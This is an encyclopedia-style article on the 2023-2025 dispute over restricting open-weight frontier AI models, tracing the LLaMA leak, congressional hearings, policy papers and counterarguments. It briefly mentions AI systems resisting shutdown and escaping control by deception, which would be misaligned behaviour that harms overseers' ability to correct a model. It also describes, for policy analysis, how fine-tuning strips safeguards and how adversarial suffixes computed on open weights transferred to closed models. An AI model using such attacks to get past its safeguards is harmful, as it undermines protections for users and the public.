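# Safety advocates' efforts to restrict open-weight frontier AI models, 2023 to 2025

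## What open weights are and how their release became a safety dispute

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Between 2023 and 2025, AI safety organizations and researchers argued that companies should not freely publish the weights of frontier models, which are models at or near the highest general capability of their time. They made this case to the US government, California and the European Union. Meta, which published some of the best-known open weights of the period, disagreed. So did many academics and software developers, who thought open release made AI safer and kept a few companies from controlling it.

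### What a holder of the weights can do

A language model turns text into numbers, combines them with its weights in a long series of calculations, and produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The weights are numbers too. A training program starts with random values and adjusts them to improve the model's predictions over an enormous body of text. The largest version of LLaMA, the Meta model whose leak set off the dispute, has 65.2 billion weights (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, *LLaMA*, 2023). At two bytes each, they take up about 130 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive, and anyone who has the file can easily copy it.

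A holder can also fine-tune the model, training it further on a much smaller set of examples to change how it behaves. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta used fine-tuning to turn a raw text predictor into a chat assistant. The team first trained the model on sample requests paired with good answers. People then compared pairs of the model's answers, and the team trained it further towards the kind they preferred. One sample request asks for a brutal, swearing insult, and the paired answer is a polite refusal. A model's habit of refusing is therefore learned and stored in the same weights as everything else, so a person who holds those weights can retrain the model with different examples.

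Making the weights is the expensive part. Engineers measure training in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of them a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per weight per token of training text: two to make the prediction and about four to work out how to correct the weights afterwards. Meta trained the largest LLaMA model on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the sum is

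6 × (65.2 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

The training took 2,048 specialized chips (GPUs) about 21 days. Someone who downloads the resulting model doesn't have to repeat that work, and the 13-billion-weight version of LLaMA runs on a single GPU. Meta's researchers later counted this saving among the benefits of open release, since other companies would not have to spend the money and use the energy again. The same saving worries safety advocates, because a group that could never afford the training can still obtain the trained model. Lawmakers later used FLOP to set compute thresholds, which are amounts of training computation above which a rule applies.

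People often call open-weight models "open source", but the term comes from software and fits them badly. Programmers can read published source code to check what a program does and repair it. They cannot read a model's sixty-five billion weights that way, and the developer often keeps the training data and training code. The licences differ too. Meta's licence for Llama 2, the successor to LLaMA, requires companies with 700 million or more monthly users to ask for permission (Fortune, 2023). The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, objected in *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* that an open-source licence may not discriminate against persons, groups or fields of endeavour.

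### Degrees of release

Developers have more than two options for releasing a model. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) sorted systems announced between 2018 and 2022 into six levels of access.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | DeepMind's language model Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Wider access step by step, with time for research between the steps | OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 |
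| Hosted | A simple interface to a model on the developer's servers | The image generator Midjourney |
| Cloud-based or API | A programming interface, sometimes with fine-tuning | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, without some other components such as the training data | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | BLOOM, from the BigScience research community |

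On Solaiman's gradient of AI release, open-weight models are those that are downloadable or fully open. Staged release is a schedule rather than a level of access, and GPT-2, which was released in stages, ended up downloadable. Solaiman's main point is that each step towards openness makes outside audits and research easier but makes risks harder to control.

Published weights are hard to control partly because nobody can recall them. A company that runs a model as a service can withdraw or replace a faulty version for every user overnight. Once weights are published, copies sit on other people's machines, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, anyone can keep studying, modifying, sharing and using them.

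The developer also cannot see what people do with the model. A service operator can log requests, limit how many a user sends and close an account that looks suspicious. Solaiman noted that downloadable models are better for research but hard to track for misuse. Both are true because the work happens on the user's own computer.

Finally, a holder can alter the safeguards. Some are separate programs, such as filters that screen requests and answers, and a holder can leave them out. Others are trained into the weights, and fine-tuning can weaken them. Researchers use the term tamper resistance for how well safeguards survive such changes. They have since tested how easily people can remove safeguards and how resistant developers can make them. Testing a model only as released is therefore not enough. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for worst-case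 assessments of what an open-weight model can do after malicious fine-tuning.

The developer of a closed model can still respond after a problem is discovered, but keeping the weights closed does not make a model safe. Solaiman pointed out that attackers can exploit some systems just by sending them queries. Open weights are also of little use to people without the hardware to run them, which is a real obstacle for the biggest models.

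### Earlier arguments about openness

The people who built these systems inherited a strong habit of sharing. Programmers had circulated source code for decades, early internet culture tended to treat free access to information as a good in itself, and scientists expected one another to publish. Some people defended openness even in the development of technology between adversaries, where secrecy seems most natural. In a 1989 essay published with the Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit, Arthur Kantrowitz argued that secrecy harms a country more than it helps in the long run, so open societies will tend to outperform secretive ones, according to the summary in *Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness*.

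The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the vocabulary for the opposing worry in *Information Hazards* (2011), which defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He separated data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from idea hazards, where the general idea is enough to help a capable person. Weights look more like a data hazard, since they can be used without further invention. But Bostrom also warned that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and he left open whether societies should restrict some knowledge or stay committed to free inquiry and accept the consequences.

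In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom examined the sharing of source code, algorithms and ideas, with little discussion of weights. He expected more openness to do good in the short term, mostly by spreading useful tools cheaply, but he worried about the last stage of a race to build AI that surpasses human intelligence. If everyone has the same algorithms, the competitors are closer together and the leader can't pause without being overtaken. For example, if the controls that keep such a system safe take six months to build after the system itself works, a team with a long lead can take that time, but a team with close rivals would lose its lead to a less careful one. More rivals also make it likelier that at least one will go ahead without the controls.

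Bostrom weighed this against the chance that openness would stop a small group from monopolizing the benefits of AI. He quoted Elon Musk, who had given that as a reason for founding OpenAI. Bostrom also favoured openness about safety techniques and developers' goals, regardless of one's view on sharing code. In *Clopen AI*, an analysis for the Future of Life Institute, Krakovna (2016) observed that people who worked on AI safety disagreed about openness, and that many feared concentrated power. So the later campaign against open weights did not grow out of a settled view in the safety community.

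OpenAI took a cautious approach in 2019 by releasing its language model GPT-2 in stages. In February it published the smallest version, with 124 million weights. It held back the three larger ones because it feared that people would use them to produce fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. It then released the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full model of about 1.5 billion weights in November. Between releases, OpenAI gave four research institutions access to the larger models and watched online forums for signs of misuse. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that they had found minimal evidence of misuse. The lead author, Irene Solaiman, drew up the gradient four years later, when she was at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

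That result is hard to interpret. The delay may have given people time to prepare, or GPT-2 may have been too weak to be worth misusing. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that monitoring forums would miss governments and sophisticated criminals. The episode also showed that one company acting alone can delay access only briefly. Before the nine-month staged release ended, a student in Munich had replicated GPT-2 but decided, after talking to researchers, not to publish his version. In the same period, a group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that they could. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the staged release as an attempt to gain time. It suggests that a neutral board decide who gets early access, so that auditors can publish unflattering findings without fear of losing that access.

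After GPT-2, large companies mostly kept their strongest language models closed. Solaiman's timeline shows models with fewer than six billion weights clustering towards the open end and more powerful ones towards the closed end.

### LLaMA and Llama 2

Meta partly departed from this trend on 24 February 2023. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), it announced four models, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights, and offered them to researchers under a noncommercial licence. Meta said it would grant access case by case "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse". Touvron, Lavril and colleagues found that the 13-billion-weight model beat GPT-3, which was more than ten times larger, on most benchmarks.

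The restriction lasted about a week. On 3 March somebody posted a link to the full model on the message board 4chan, and copies spread by BitTorrent, which lets users pass files directly to one another. CyberScoop reported that someone asked Meta to add the download link to its LLaMA page on the code-sharing site GitHub. Solaiman had warned in February that restricting access to a downloadable system is technically unreliable, because the developer cannot stop an approved user from sending the weights to someone else.

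Reactions split at once. Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher, told people to expect a flood of personalized spam and phishing, and wrote that "Open sourcing these models was a terrible idea", as quoted in Future Timeline's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023). *Runaway LLaMA* instead argued that bad actors would use the leaked copy anyway, while conscientious researchers would respect Meta's terms and go without. It gave the example of a Stanford team that had fine-tuned LLaMA into an instruction-following model called Alpaca and was holding back the weights while it discussed the matter with Meta.

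On 6 June 2023, the leaders of the U.S. Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the leak. They accused Meta of releasing LLaMA without any meaningful assessment of the risks, and said the company should have known that the model would spread. They wrote that a closed model can be adapted in response to abuse, but an open one, once released, "will always be available to bad actors". They asked nine questions, including whether Meta had considered giving researchers access through an API, and whether it had any guidelines for withholding models that were above a certain size or highly capable at particular tasks.

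The senators had a stronger argument about irreversibility than about harm. They warned of spam, fraud, malware, harassment and obscene material. But the actual uses of LLaMA they cited were automated Tinder conversations and Alpaca, whose public demonstration Stanford had taken down after it gave false and troubling answers. They also complained that LLaMA would write a fake plea for money from someone's son, while ChatGPT refused. But LLaMA was a raw model that Meta had offered for research, and ChatGPT was a finished product that OpenAI had trained to refuse. The harms they named were also everyday ones, very different from Bostrom's race to superhuman AI. And they conceded that open models let more people find and fix weaknesses, and that closed development could entrench the biggest companies.

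Defenders of open source still took the letter as a threat. Zuckerberg declined to comment for VentureBeat's article *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*, but reaffirmed the company's commitment to open science. In the same article, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, spoke of a "politics of intimidation" and said that both officials and makers of closed software had reasons to oppose open source.

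Six weeks later, on 18 July 2023, Meta released Llama 2 free of charge for research and commercial use, without the case-by-case approval of researchers it had required in February (Meta, 2023). The company said it had received more than 100,000 requests for the first LLaMA. It also argued that open release improves safety, because many developers testing a model will find and fix problems faster than one company can.

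Meta had done more to prepare this release. It trained the chat versions to refuse harmful requests, hired outside testers to attack them (a practice called red-teaming) and published a policy of forbidden uses. It delayed the 34-billion-weight version because, according to Touvron and colleagues, the team had not had time to red-team it sufficiently. But Meta also published the raw pretrained models, which had no safety training, and advised their users to be particularly cautious. Anyone who wanted a Llama 2 that did not refuse could use one of these instead of removing the safety training from a chat version.

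Llama 2 was some way behind the best closed models. On MMLU, a test of exam-style questions across many subjects, the largest version scored 68.9, close to the 70.0 of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 but well below GPT-4's 86.4. On a standard programming test, it scored 29.9, compared with GPT-4's 67.0. Because Llama 2 was not a frontier model, people who wanted to restrict frontier weights were arguing mainly about the models Meta might publish next.

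## The case for restricting the release of powerful weights

On 25 July 2023, a week after Meta released Llama 2, the Senate subcommittee whose leaders had complained about the LLaMA leak held a hearing on how to regulate AI. All three witnesses wanted limits on the most powerful models. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells access to its closed model, Claude. Yoshua Bengio, of the University of Montreal, shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, the technique behind modern AI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, studies how people can keep control of machines more capable than themselves.

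Two long papers from the same year made the case more carefully. In July, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, proposed rules for the developers of the most capable models. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, then dealt with release itself. Both groups included researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization. Put together, the argument runs like this:

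1. AI models will soon be able to help people cause mass harm.
2. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can withdraw them or control how people use them.
3. Publication helps attackers before defenders can adapt.
4. Developers can provide many of the benefits of open release in less risky ways.
5. So developers should not publish the weights of some models, at least at first.

Seger and colleagues argued for every step, while the others relied mostly on the first two. Amodei and Bengio talked about what models would soon be able to do and about losing control of them after release. Anderljung and colleagues even conceded that AI might help defenders more than attackers in finding software flaws.

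### The forecast of dangerous capabilities

The first premise is a forecast, because none of these experts thought that the open models of 2023 could cause a catastrophe. Seger and colleagues wrote that they did not claim existing models were already too risky. Amodei told the senators that the risks of the open models released so far were "relatively limited", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the official record of the hearing.

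The two papers defined the models of concern differently. Anderljung and colleagues used "frontier AI" for highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Their examples included a model that lets a non-expert design and make a new biological weapon, and one that escapes human control by deception. Seger and colleagues avoided the word "frontier" because the frontier moves. A model that can help someone build a weapon is still dangerous two years later, when better models exist. They were concerned with extreme harm, and cited earlier work that put this at tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

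Nobody can reliably predict which models will have such abilities. Anderljung and colleagues explained that a model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers add computation and data, but particular skills sometimes appear quite suddenly. Their examples included modular arithmetic and answering questions in Farsi, though they acknowledged that other researchers dispute the pattern. Users also discover abilities that the developer missed, such as language models' ability to solve problems better when told to reason step by step. A model can therefore pass its tests and later turn out to be dangerous. As a rough first filter, Anderljung and colleagues suggested looking at models trained with more than about 10²⁶ FLOP, which was perhaps more than any model had used by then and about 180 times the figure for the largest LLaMA.

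Amodei made the most specific forecast. Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to find out whether AI could supply the specialized knowledge that would-be makers of biological weapons can't get from Google or textbooks. Amodei wrote in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* (2023) that current systems could fill in some of the difficult steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from this, he saw a substantial risk that systems would fill in all of them within two to three years unless developers added safeguards.

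The public evidence for such a serious claim was thin. Amodei described the findings only in outline and offered senators a private briefing, so outsiders could not check them. He also extrapolated from some of the steps to all of them, and the last steps might be the hardest. Seger and colleagues cited Anthropic's forecast too, so their paper does not independently confirm it. Even so, the example became common. In November 2023, Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that people had repeatedly cited biological weapons as a reason for caution about open release. Researchers have since tested the claim in controlled studies of uplift.

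Bengio also worried about AI systems escaping human control. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he wrote that developers can't guarantee that a system will pursue the goal they intended. A capable system might resist being turned off because that would keep it from achieving its goal, even if its user isn't malicious. This is why the first of the four factors he asked governments to control was access, meaning how many people can run and modify powerful systems. He compared this to flying passenger jets, which societies allow only a few carefully selected people to do.

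### Losing control after release

The LLaMA leak had already illustrated the second premise. Amodei told the subcommittee that after an uncontrolled release, "It's entirely out of your hands."

Seger and colleagues noted that deleting a single line of code disables the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Fine-tuning a released model to give it new dangerous skills is harder, they wrote, because it takes suitable training examples, computing power and roughly the expertise of someone who has taken a graduate course in machine learning.

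A company that publishes a model's weights can also help people attack its competitors' closed models. Researchers used the weights of two open models, Llama 2 and Vicuna, to calculate strings of characters that, when added to the end of a harmful request, make a model comply. The same strings worked on GPT-4, Google's Bard and Claude, whose weights the researchers did not have.

Attackers also need little money to use a released model. Seger and colleagues estimated that Meta spent $1.7 million to $3.4 million on computing to train the largest Llama 2 model, while running it on a 750-word prompt costs 0.2 to 6 cents. Running a model for millions of users is expensive, but an attacker may need only a few good answers, such as the location of one critical flaw in the software that runs a power grid.

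Because release is irreversible, there is a reason to wait even when the danger is uncertain. A developer can still publish a withheld model if it proves harmless, but can't recall a published one that proves dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues compared this to the way security researchers keep quiet about a software flaw until the company has had time to fix it. They thought it might be prudent not to open-source potentially dangerous frontier models "until safe deployment is demonstrably feasible". Researchers and businesses lose the use of the model in the meantime, and a developer should weigh that loss against the chance to learn more before taking an irreversible step.

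Keeping weights closed gains only a limited amount of time, though. Anderljung and colleagues collected cases of AI capabilities spreading:

| Original | What followed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | Users posted the weights online | About a week |
| ChatGPT | Stanford's Alpaca, an attempt to recreate it for under $600 | About 3 months |
| GPT-3 | DeepMind's Gopher, which outperformed it | About 7 months |
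| AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures | The open-source OpenFold | About 2 years |

They warned that these cases might not be typical, and cited research finding that cheap imitations like Alpaca fall short of the original. But they wrote that other developers commonly reproduce or improve on a new result within one to two years, even when the first developer offers it only through an API. Thieves may get the weights sooner. The case for restriction therefore depends on people using the delay to prepare. For example, the paper called for companies that make DNA to order to screen for dangerous sequences.

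### Why openness might favour attackers

Supporters of open source answer worries about misuse with the reasonable argument that publication also helps defenders. Seger and colleagues agreed that this is often true of software. Attackers can find many flaws without seeing the source code, so publishing it helps them relatively little. Once a defender spots a flaw, a programmer can usually fix it completely and send the fix to users through an automatic update.

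To explain why AI might be different, the paper used a framework by Shevlane and Dafoe. The framework has five factors: whether attackers and defenders could have got the knowledge anyway, whether they can use it, how many extra people will help with defences after publication, whether a good fix exists, and how easily that fix reaches everyone. AI models do badly on the last two. Developers don't understand the inner workings of their models well enough to find the source of many failures, and some failures are hard to separate from normal use. For example, a model may be unable to tell a legitimate instruction from one that an attacker has hidden in a document.

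Even when a fix exists, some users of open weights won't want it. A safety update often stops a model from doing things its users want, whereas an ordinary software update makes a program work better and protects the person who installs it. Someone who uses an image generator to make nude art has a reason to keep the old version, and a criminal has a stronger one. Other developers may also have built the flawed model into their products without realizing it needs replacing.

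This is the weakest part of the argument, and Seger and colleagues called their conclusion tentative. They expected the balance between attackers and defenders to vary with the model, its uses and which parts the developer publishes. They were more confident that openness favours attackers more in AI than in software, but openness in AI could still help defenders more overall. The balance also depends on what other developers have already released, because attackers might have been able to get the knowledge anyway.

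### Other ways to get the benefits

Seger and colleagues accepted that open source had done far more good than harm in software and, up to then, in AI. They looked at three benefits people claim for it and suggested other ways to achieve each.

The first benefit of open weights is that thousands of outsiders can test the model for problems, including those that appear only after fine-tuning. Developers could instead give selected auditors the weights under contract, or offer researchers an API that lets them modify the model on the company's servers. They could also pay members of the public who report safety failures. When OpenAI tried this with ChatGPT, it received more than 1,500 submissions for $20,000 in prizes, but they seemed to reveal few problems that its own testers had missed.

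The same tools would help with the second benefit, faster progress. An API is often enough for measuring what a model can do, but interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, needs nearly full access to the weights. Seger and colleagues replied that interpretability methods could not yet handle the largest models, so researchers would lose little. That reply gets weaker as the methods improve. They also admitted that developers might favour friendly researchers or steer outside research through the kinds of access they allow, and suggested that an independent body should decide who gets access.

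Seger and colleagues were more sceptical that openness would deliver the third benefit, spreading control over AI. People who download a model can adapt it, but very few can afford to train a competitor. The original developer can also build other people's improvements into its own products and hire programmers who already know its tools. Open weights give the general public little say over how companies develop AI. They recommended citizens' assemblies, changes to how AI companies are run, and government regulation. They also pointed out that publishing a powerful model is itself a major decision that a private company makes for everyone else.

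That is a fair point against Meta, but it applies equally to a company that keeps its weights closed. Many of the alternatives also depended on institutions that did not yet exist. The paper described research APIs with full enough access as a hope, and a body to allocate access as a possibility. Without them, restricting weights would leave more control with the developer.

### What the advocates asked for in 2023

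On 29 September 2023, protesters gathered outside Meta's office in San Francisco. They wanted Meta to stop publishing the weights of its AI models, a practice they called "irreversible proliferation", according to the notice in insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023). The organizer, Holly Elmore, argued in *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation Sept 29* that Meta's models were "fundamentally unsafe" because anyone could remove their safety measures, and that the next ones would have more dangerous capabilities. She also called on Meta to take responsibility for harms caused by its AI. Others saw openness as the only way to ensure trust in the technology, according to IEEE Spectrum's report on the protest, quoted in beSpacific's *Protesters Decry Meta's "Irreversible Proliferation" of AI*.

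The protesters' language about present models went well beyond what Amodei or Seger and colleagues had said. Their demand was also simpler, since it set no capability level below which Meta could keep publishing models. Most other proposals covered only some models. Anderljung and colleagues recorded that Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, was among those who wanted a licensing system.

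| Who | What they asked for | Which models |
|---|---|---|
| Elmore and the protesters | Meta should stop publishing weights | Meta's AI models, at any level of capability |
| Bengio, speaking at the hearing | Developers should avoid releasing more weights | Large pretrained models |
| Bengio, in writing | Only licence holders should have access to source code and trained models | Advanced models above a "critical threshold of competency" |
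| Matheny | A licensing system that prevents free sharing | Models above a certain size and capability |
| Amodei | Developers should have to pass safety tests before release | New models, open or closed |
| Anderljung and colleagues | No open release until it is safe, with licensing as an option | Frontier models with potentially dangerous capabilities |
| Seger and colleagues | Risk assessment first, then staged or restricted access where necessary | Highly capable models whose risks outweigh the benefits of openness |
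| Russell | Possible liability for publishers, and forced recalls | Models ripe for misuse, and any system that breaks set rules |

Nobody in the table asked for a permanent ban on all open-weight models. Both papers limited their demands to dangerous models from the start. A later accusation that safety advocates retreated from a total ban to a capability threshold could only apply to people like the protesters, or to Bengio's remark at the hearing.

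Bengio's own position shows how easily demands for a halt and for a threshold could be confused. When Senator Blumenthal asked about threats to elections, Bengio pointed out that someone could cheaply fine-tune a published model to behave like an internet troll. One immediate fix, he said, was "to avoid releasing more of these pretrained large models". That sounds like a halt, but in his written testimony for the same hearing he proposed limiting access only above a threshold. Later in the hearing he said that dangerous code was "a tiny minority" of all open-source code, and that the government should define a dangerous system and keep updating the definition. The Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript supports reading him as wanting a threshold and, until governments set one, a pause by the few companies able to train such models.

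He also quoted his colleague Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning: "If nuclear bombs were software, would you allow open source of nuclear bombs?" The answer is obviously no, but the comparison assumes that AI models are like nuclear bombs. Bombs have almost no peaceful use, while people use language models mostly for harmless things. The case for restricting a particular model depends on whether it adds enough danger to outweigh those uses.

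#### Licensing and testing

Licensing was the strongest legal tool proposed. Senator Blumenthal listed it among the ideas on which he saw bipartisan agreement. Anderljung and colleagues described two versions. A developer might need a licence to deploy a model widely, as a drug company needs approval before selling a medicine. It might also need one to develop the model, because thieves can steal weights before release. Governments already control some research this way, for example by requiring laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens to register and accept inspections.

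But the paper presented licensing as one option among several, suitable only for the highest-risk AI and only if weaker rules seemed inadequate. It said that requiring licenses for the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. It also warned that regulation can strengthen the companies that already dominate an industry, and that a regulator without enough expertise may end up serving the companies it oversees.

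The paper's example release policy would place no extra restrictions on a model with no severe risks. If testers found nothing severe but remained unsure, the developer might keep the weights from high-risk parties and monitor the model for about 12 months. A model with both dangerous and safe uses would need strong safeguards, such as checks on customers' identities and limits on fine-tuning. If the developer could not reduce a severe risk with enough confidence, it should not deploy the model and should consider deleting it. The paper counted a capability as dangerous only if access to the model significantly increased the risk of harm compared with having no access. This is a test of marginal risk, which supporters of open release would soon use to criticize safety advocates.

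Amodei wanted compulsory testing and said either a new agency or an existing one could run it. Developers would test models during training and again before release, starting with threats to national security such as biological weapons. He accepted that strict standards might slow AI development substantially. He did not object to small and medium-sized open models, but challenged supporters of larger releases to find ways to make safeguards harder to remove.

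Some of the people who made these proposals had a commercial interest in them. Amodei's company competed with open models, and *Frontier AI Regulation* had contributors who worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Bengio and Russell, who made similar arguments, were academics. Bengio wanted many of the licensed organizations to have a legal duty to spread the benefits, so that licensing would not concentrate power in a few companies. Seger and colleagues acknowledged that companies might use safety as an excuse to gain an advantage over competitors.

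#### Staged release and liability

Seger and colleagues suggested staged release, which OpenAI had tried with GPT-2, as one of the main alternatives. The developer would offer each version through an API and use what it learned to help decide whether to publish the weights at the end. Having to add many safeguards along the way would count against publishing, because anyone with the weights could remove them. Seger and colleagues recognized that a careful company might lose customers to faster competitors unless regulators held the whole industry to the same process.

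They also wanted developers to let testers fine-tune a model before any open release. If the risks turned out to be too high, the developer would withhold the weights, though better defences could make the same model safe to release later.

Russell wanted the open-source community to start thinking about whether it should be liable for releasing things that are "ripe for misuse". He imagined a company selling enriched uranium in supermarkets with a label advising customers not to put too much of it in one place. If someone bought several pounds and built a bomb, he said, nobody would think the label freed the company from responsibility. Seger and colleagues thought existing negligence law might cover some reckless releases. But they noted that it is hard to prove a developer caused harm when a criminal acted in between, and that courts act only after a release, so they saw liability as an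 addition to regulation.

Russell's other proposal was meant for all AI but would have been harder on open models. He wanted the government to force companies to withdraw any system that broke certain rules, for instance by helping terrorists build biological weapons, until they could show that it would never happen again. A company could comply by switching off a closed model, but it had no way to withdraw weights it had already published.

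## The case for open release

Some supporters of open release thought AI could be dangerous. Jeremy Howard, a founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, wrote *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) after looking for ways the proposals in *Frontier AI Regulation*, the paper by Anderljung and colleagues, could fail. If AI progress stalls, he wrote, the proposed rules would be unnecessary and might shield some companies from competition, which society could tolerate. But if AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, the rules would leave only a few companies with access to the full version, and he thought that could destroy society.

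A broader group signed the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, an open letter organized in autumn 2023 by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. The 1,821 signatories included Yann LeCun of Meta, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the journalist Maria Ressa. They accepted that people can abuse openly available models, but argued that people can abuse proprietary ones too, and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They called it naive at best to think that "tight and proprietary control" was the only protection against large-scale harm.

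Few people on the other side held quite that view. Both Bengio, and Seger and colleagues, wanted to restrict only models above some level of danger. The letter's signatories acknowledged that they disagreed about how developers should release open models. The letter is good evidence that many experts distrusted closed development, but it doesn't show that they would have published a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

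### Outside research and structured access

The simplest argument for open weights is that they let more people find a model's flaws. Howard quoted researchers at Stanford and Princeton, who had told the US government that experts in many fields can examine an open model, while flaws in a closed one may go unnoticed until they cause harm.

The attack on Llama 2 and Vicuna that Seger and colleagues described is a good example. A person who has the weights can calculate how changing each token of a request would affect the chance of a harmful answer, and use this to search for a string that makes the model comply. A chat service shows only the answers, so the same search is much harder. Seger and colleagues counted the study as a drawback of openness, but it was also a benefit, because the companies learned about a weakness their models shared.

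Advocates of restriction replied that researchers could do such work through structured access, such as the research APIs and auditing contracts that Seger and colleagues had proposed. Structured access would technically have been enough for the attack study, because the researchers could have used a company's servers to run their calculations on the weights.

But they would also have needed permission from a company whose product they were trying to break. This is the weakest point of structured access, because the independent body that Seger and colleagues wanted to make such decisions did not exist. Even a fair body would probably favour established institutions over people like the Munich student who replicated GPT-2.

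The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic warned that AI might cause human extinction but kept building stronger models, partly on the grounds that studying the risks properly requires the best models. Howard argued that if this is true, outsiders need the best models too.

This is a strong argument for giving outside researchers deep access to frontier models, but a weaker one for giving everybody the weights, since most people who download a model are not studying its safety. Many studies can also use models well behind the frontier, as the attack study did with Llama 2. The exceptions are studies of abilities or behaviour that only the strongest models have.

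### Who holds the power

Howard's main argument was about power. He wrote that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never help someone do harm, just as nobody can guarantee that of a computer or a pen. If a law demands such a guarantee, he argued, the developer can't give people the model itself and can only offer a narrow service, such as ChatGPT, while its own staff keep the full version.

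Howard expected the gap between people with the full model and everyone else to grow. People with the full model can fine-tune it, study its inner workings and use it to build the next one. If most people got their information through that model, the company that controlled it could also influence what they believed. Rivals would then do whatever they could to catch up, some by stealing the weights through blackmail or bribery and others by training their own models. Howard put the cost of training GPT-4 at perhaps $100 million, which many large companies and most governments could afford. He thought the rich and the unscrupulous would end up with powerful AI and everyone else with a restricted version.

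Mark Zuckerberg made a similar case for Meta in his July 2024 letter *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. According to Time, he argued that most worries about open release were unfounded and presented Meta's strategy as a democratizing force. Two years later, he said in an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) that he was "more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks others were discussing.

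Open weights also give power to attackers. Howard replied that most people aren't bad and would use the models to create and to protect. That is true, but the share of well-meaning users may not matter much for the worst harms, because if a model could help someone start a pandemic, the good done by a million other users would not make up for it.

Advocates of restriction have a harder time addressing the power of developers. A rule against publishing weights does not stop a company from using its best model for its own ends. Bengio tried to deal with this by suggesting that licensed organizations should have a legal duty to spread the benefits. Howard thought licensing would make things worse, because a licensing board captured by the industry would decide who could build the most powerful technology in the world. He was criticizing the strongest of the paper's options, but anyone who wants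 companies to keep their weights closed still needs another way to hold them in check. In 2023, the proposals for that were much vaguer than the proposals for restricting release.

### Privacy and competition

People who use a closed model have to send their questions and documents to the company that runs it, and they can't check whether the company protects their data. According to Axios, Meta's policies in August 2026 let it use nearly every interaction with its Meta AI assistant for training, although the company had recently added an incognito mode. A hospital or law firm that runs an open-weight model on its own machines doesn't have to trust anyone else with its files.

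Running open-weight models on personal computers used to be practical only for small models. In October 2026, Meta published an open-weight model with 816 billion weights. The model uses only 42 billion of them for each token, and two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each can hold it, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

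When people run an open-weight model on their own computers, the developer can't see their requests. This protects honest users' privacy but also hides criminal use, and no technical fix can give privacy only to honest users. Most people who need privacy don't need the most capable model, though, so a rule that applied only above a high capability threshold would still leave them plenty of models to choose from.

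Open release also increases competition. Several companies, including Groq, Fireworks AI and Together AI, sell access to Meta's open model, so a customer who dislikes one company's price can get the same model from another. Only the developer and its partners can sell a closed model. Time reported that Meta's free models were putting financial pressure on its competitors in 2024. An open model that is a little behind the frontier can still hold down prices, though it won't help a business that needs the best model.

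This kind of competition also depends on a rich company being willing to pay for the training and give away the result. The company can decide not to publish its next model, though users can keep the weights they have already downloaded.

### Helping defenders and regulating use

Howard preferred to regulate what people do with AI. He argued that if someone uses a general-purpose tool to commit a crime, the law usually punishes that person, not the toolmaker. In his view, a model is a mathematical function that turns one set of numbers into another, so it can't hurt anyone until somebody connects it to something. He later sharpened the distinction in *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), defining release as providing the weights and code to someone else, and deployment as running a system that uses them. A regulator could leave release alone and set strict rules for deployment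 in, say, medicine.

He also wanted governments to protect the things that an attacker would need. If a benchtop DNA printer could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, for example, securing every such printer would be a big job, but Howard thought it would be smaller and less intrusive than restricting the world's computers. He expected AI to help find the weak points. He reasoned that a model would have to identify a vulnerable piece of equipment before it could exploit it, and that defenders could use the same model to find the equipment first.

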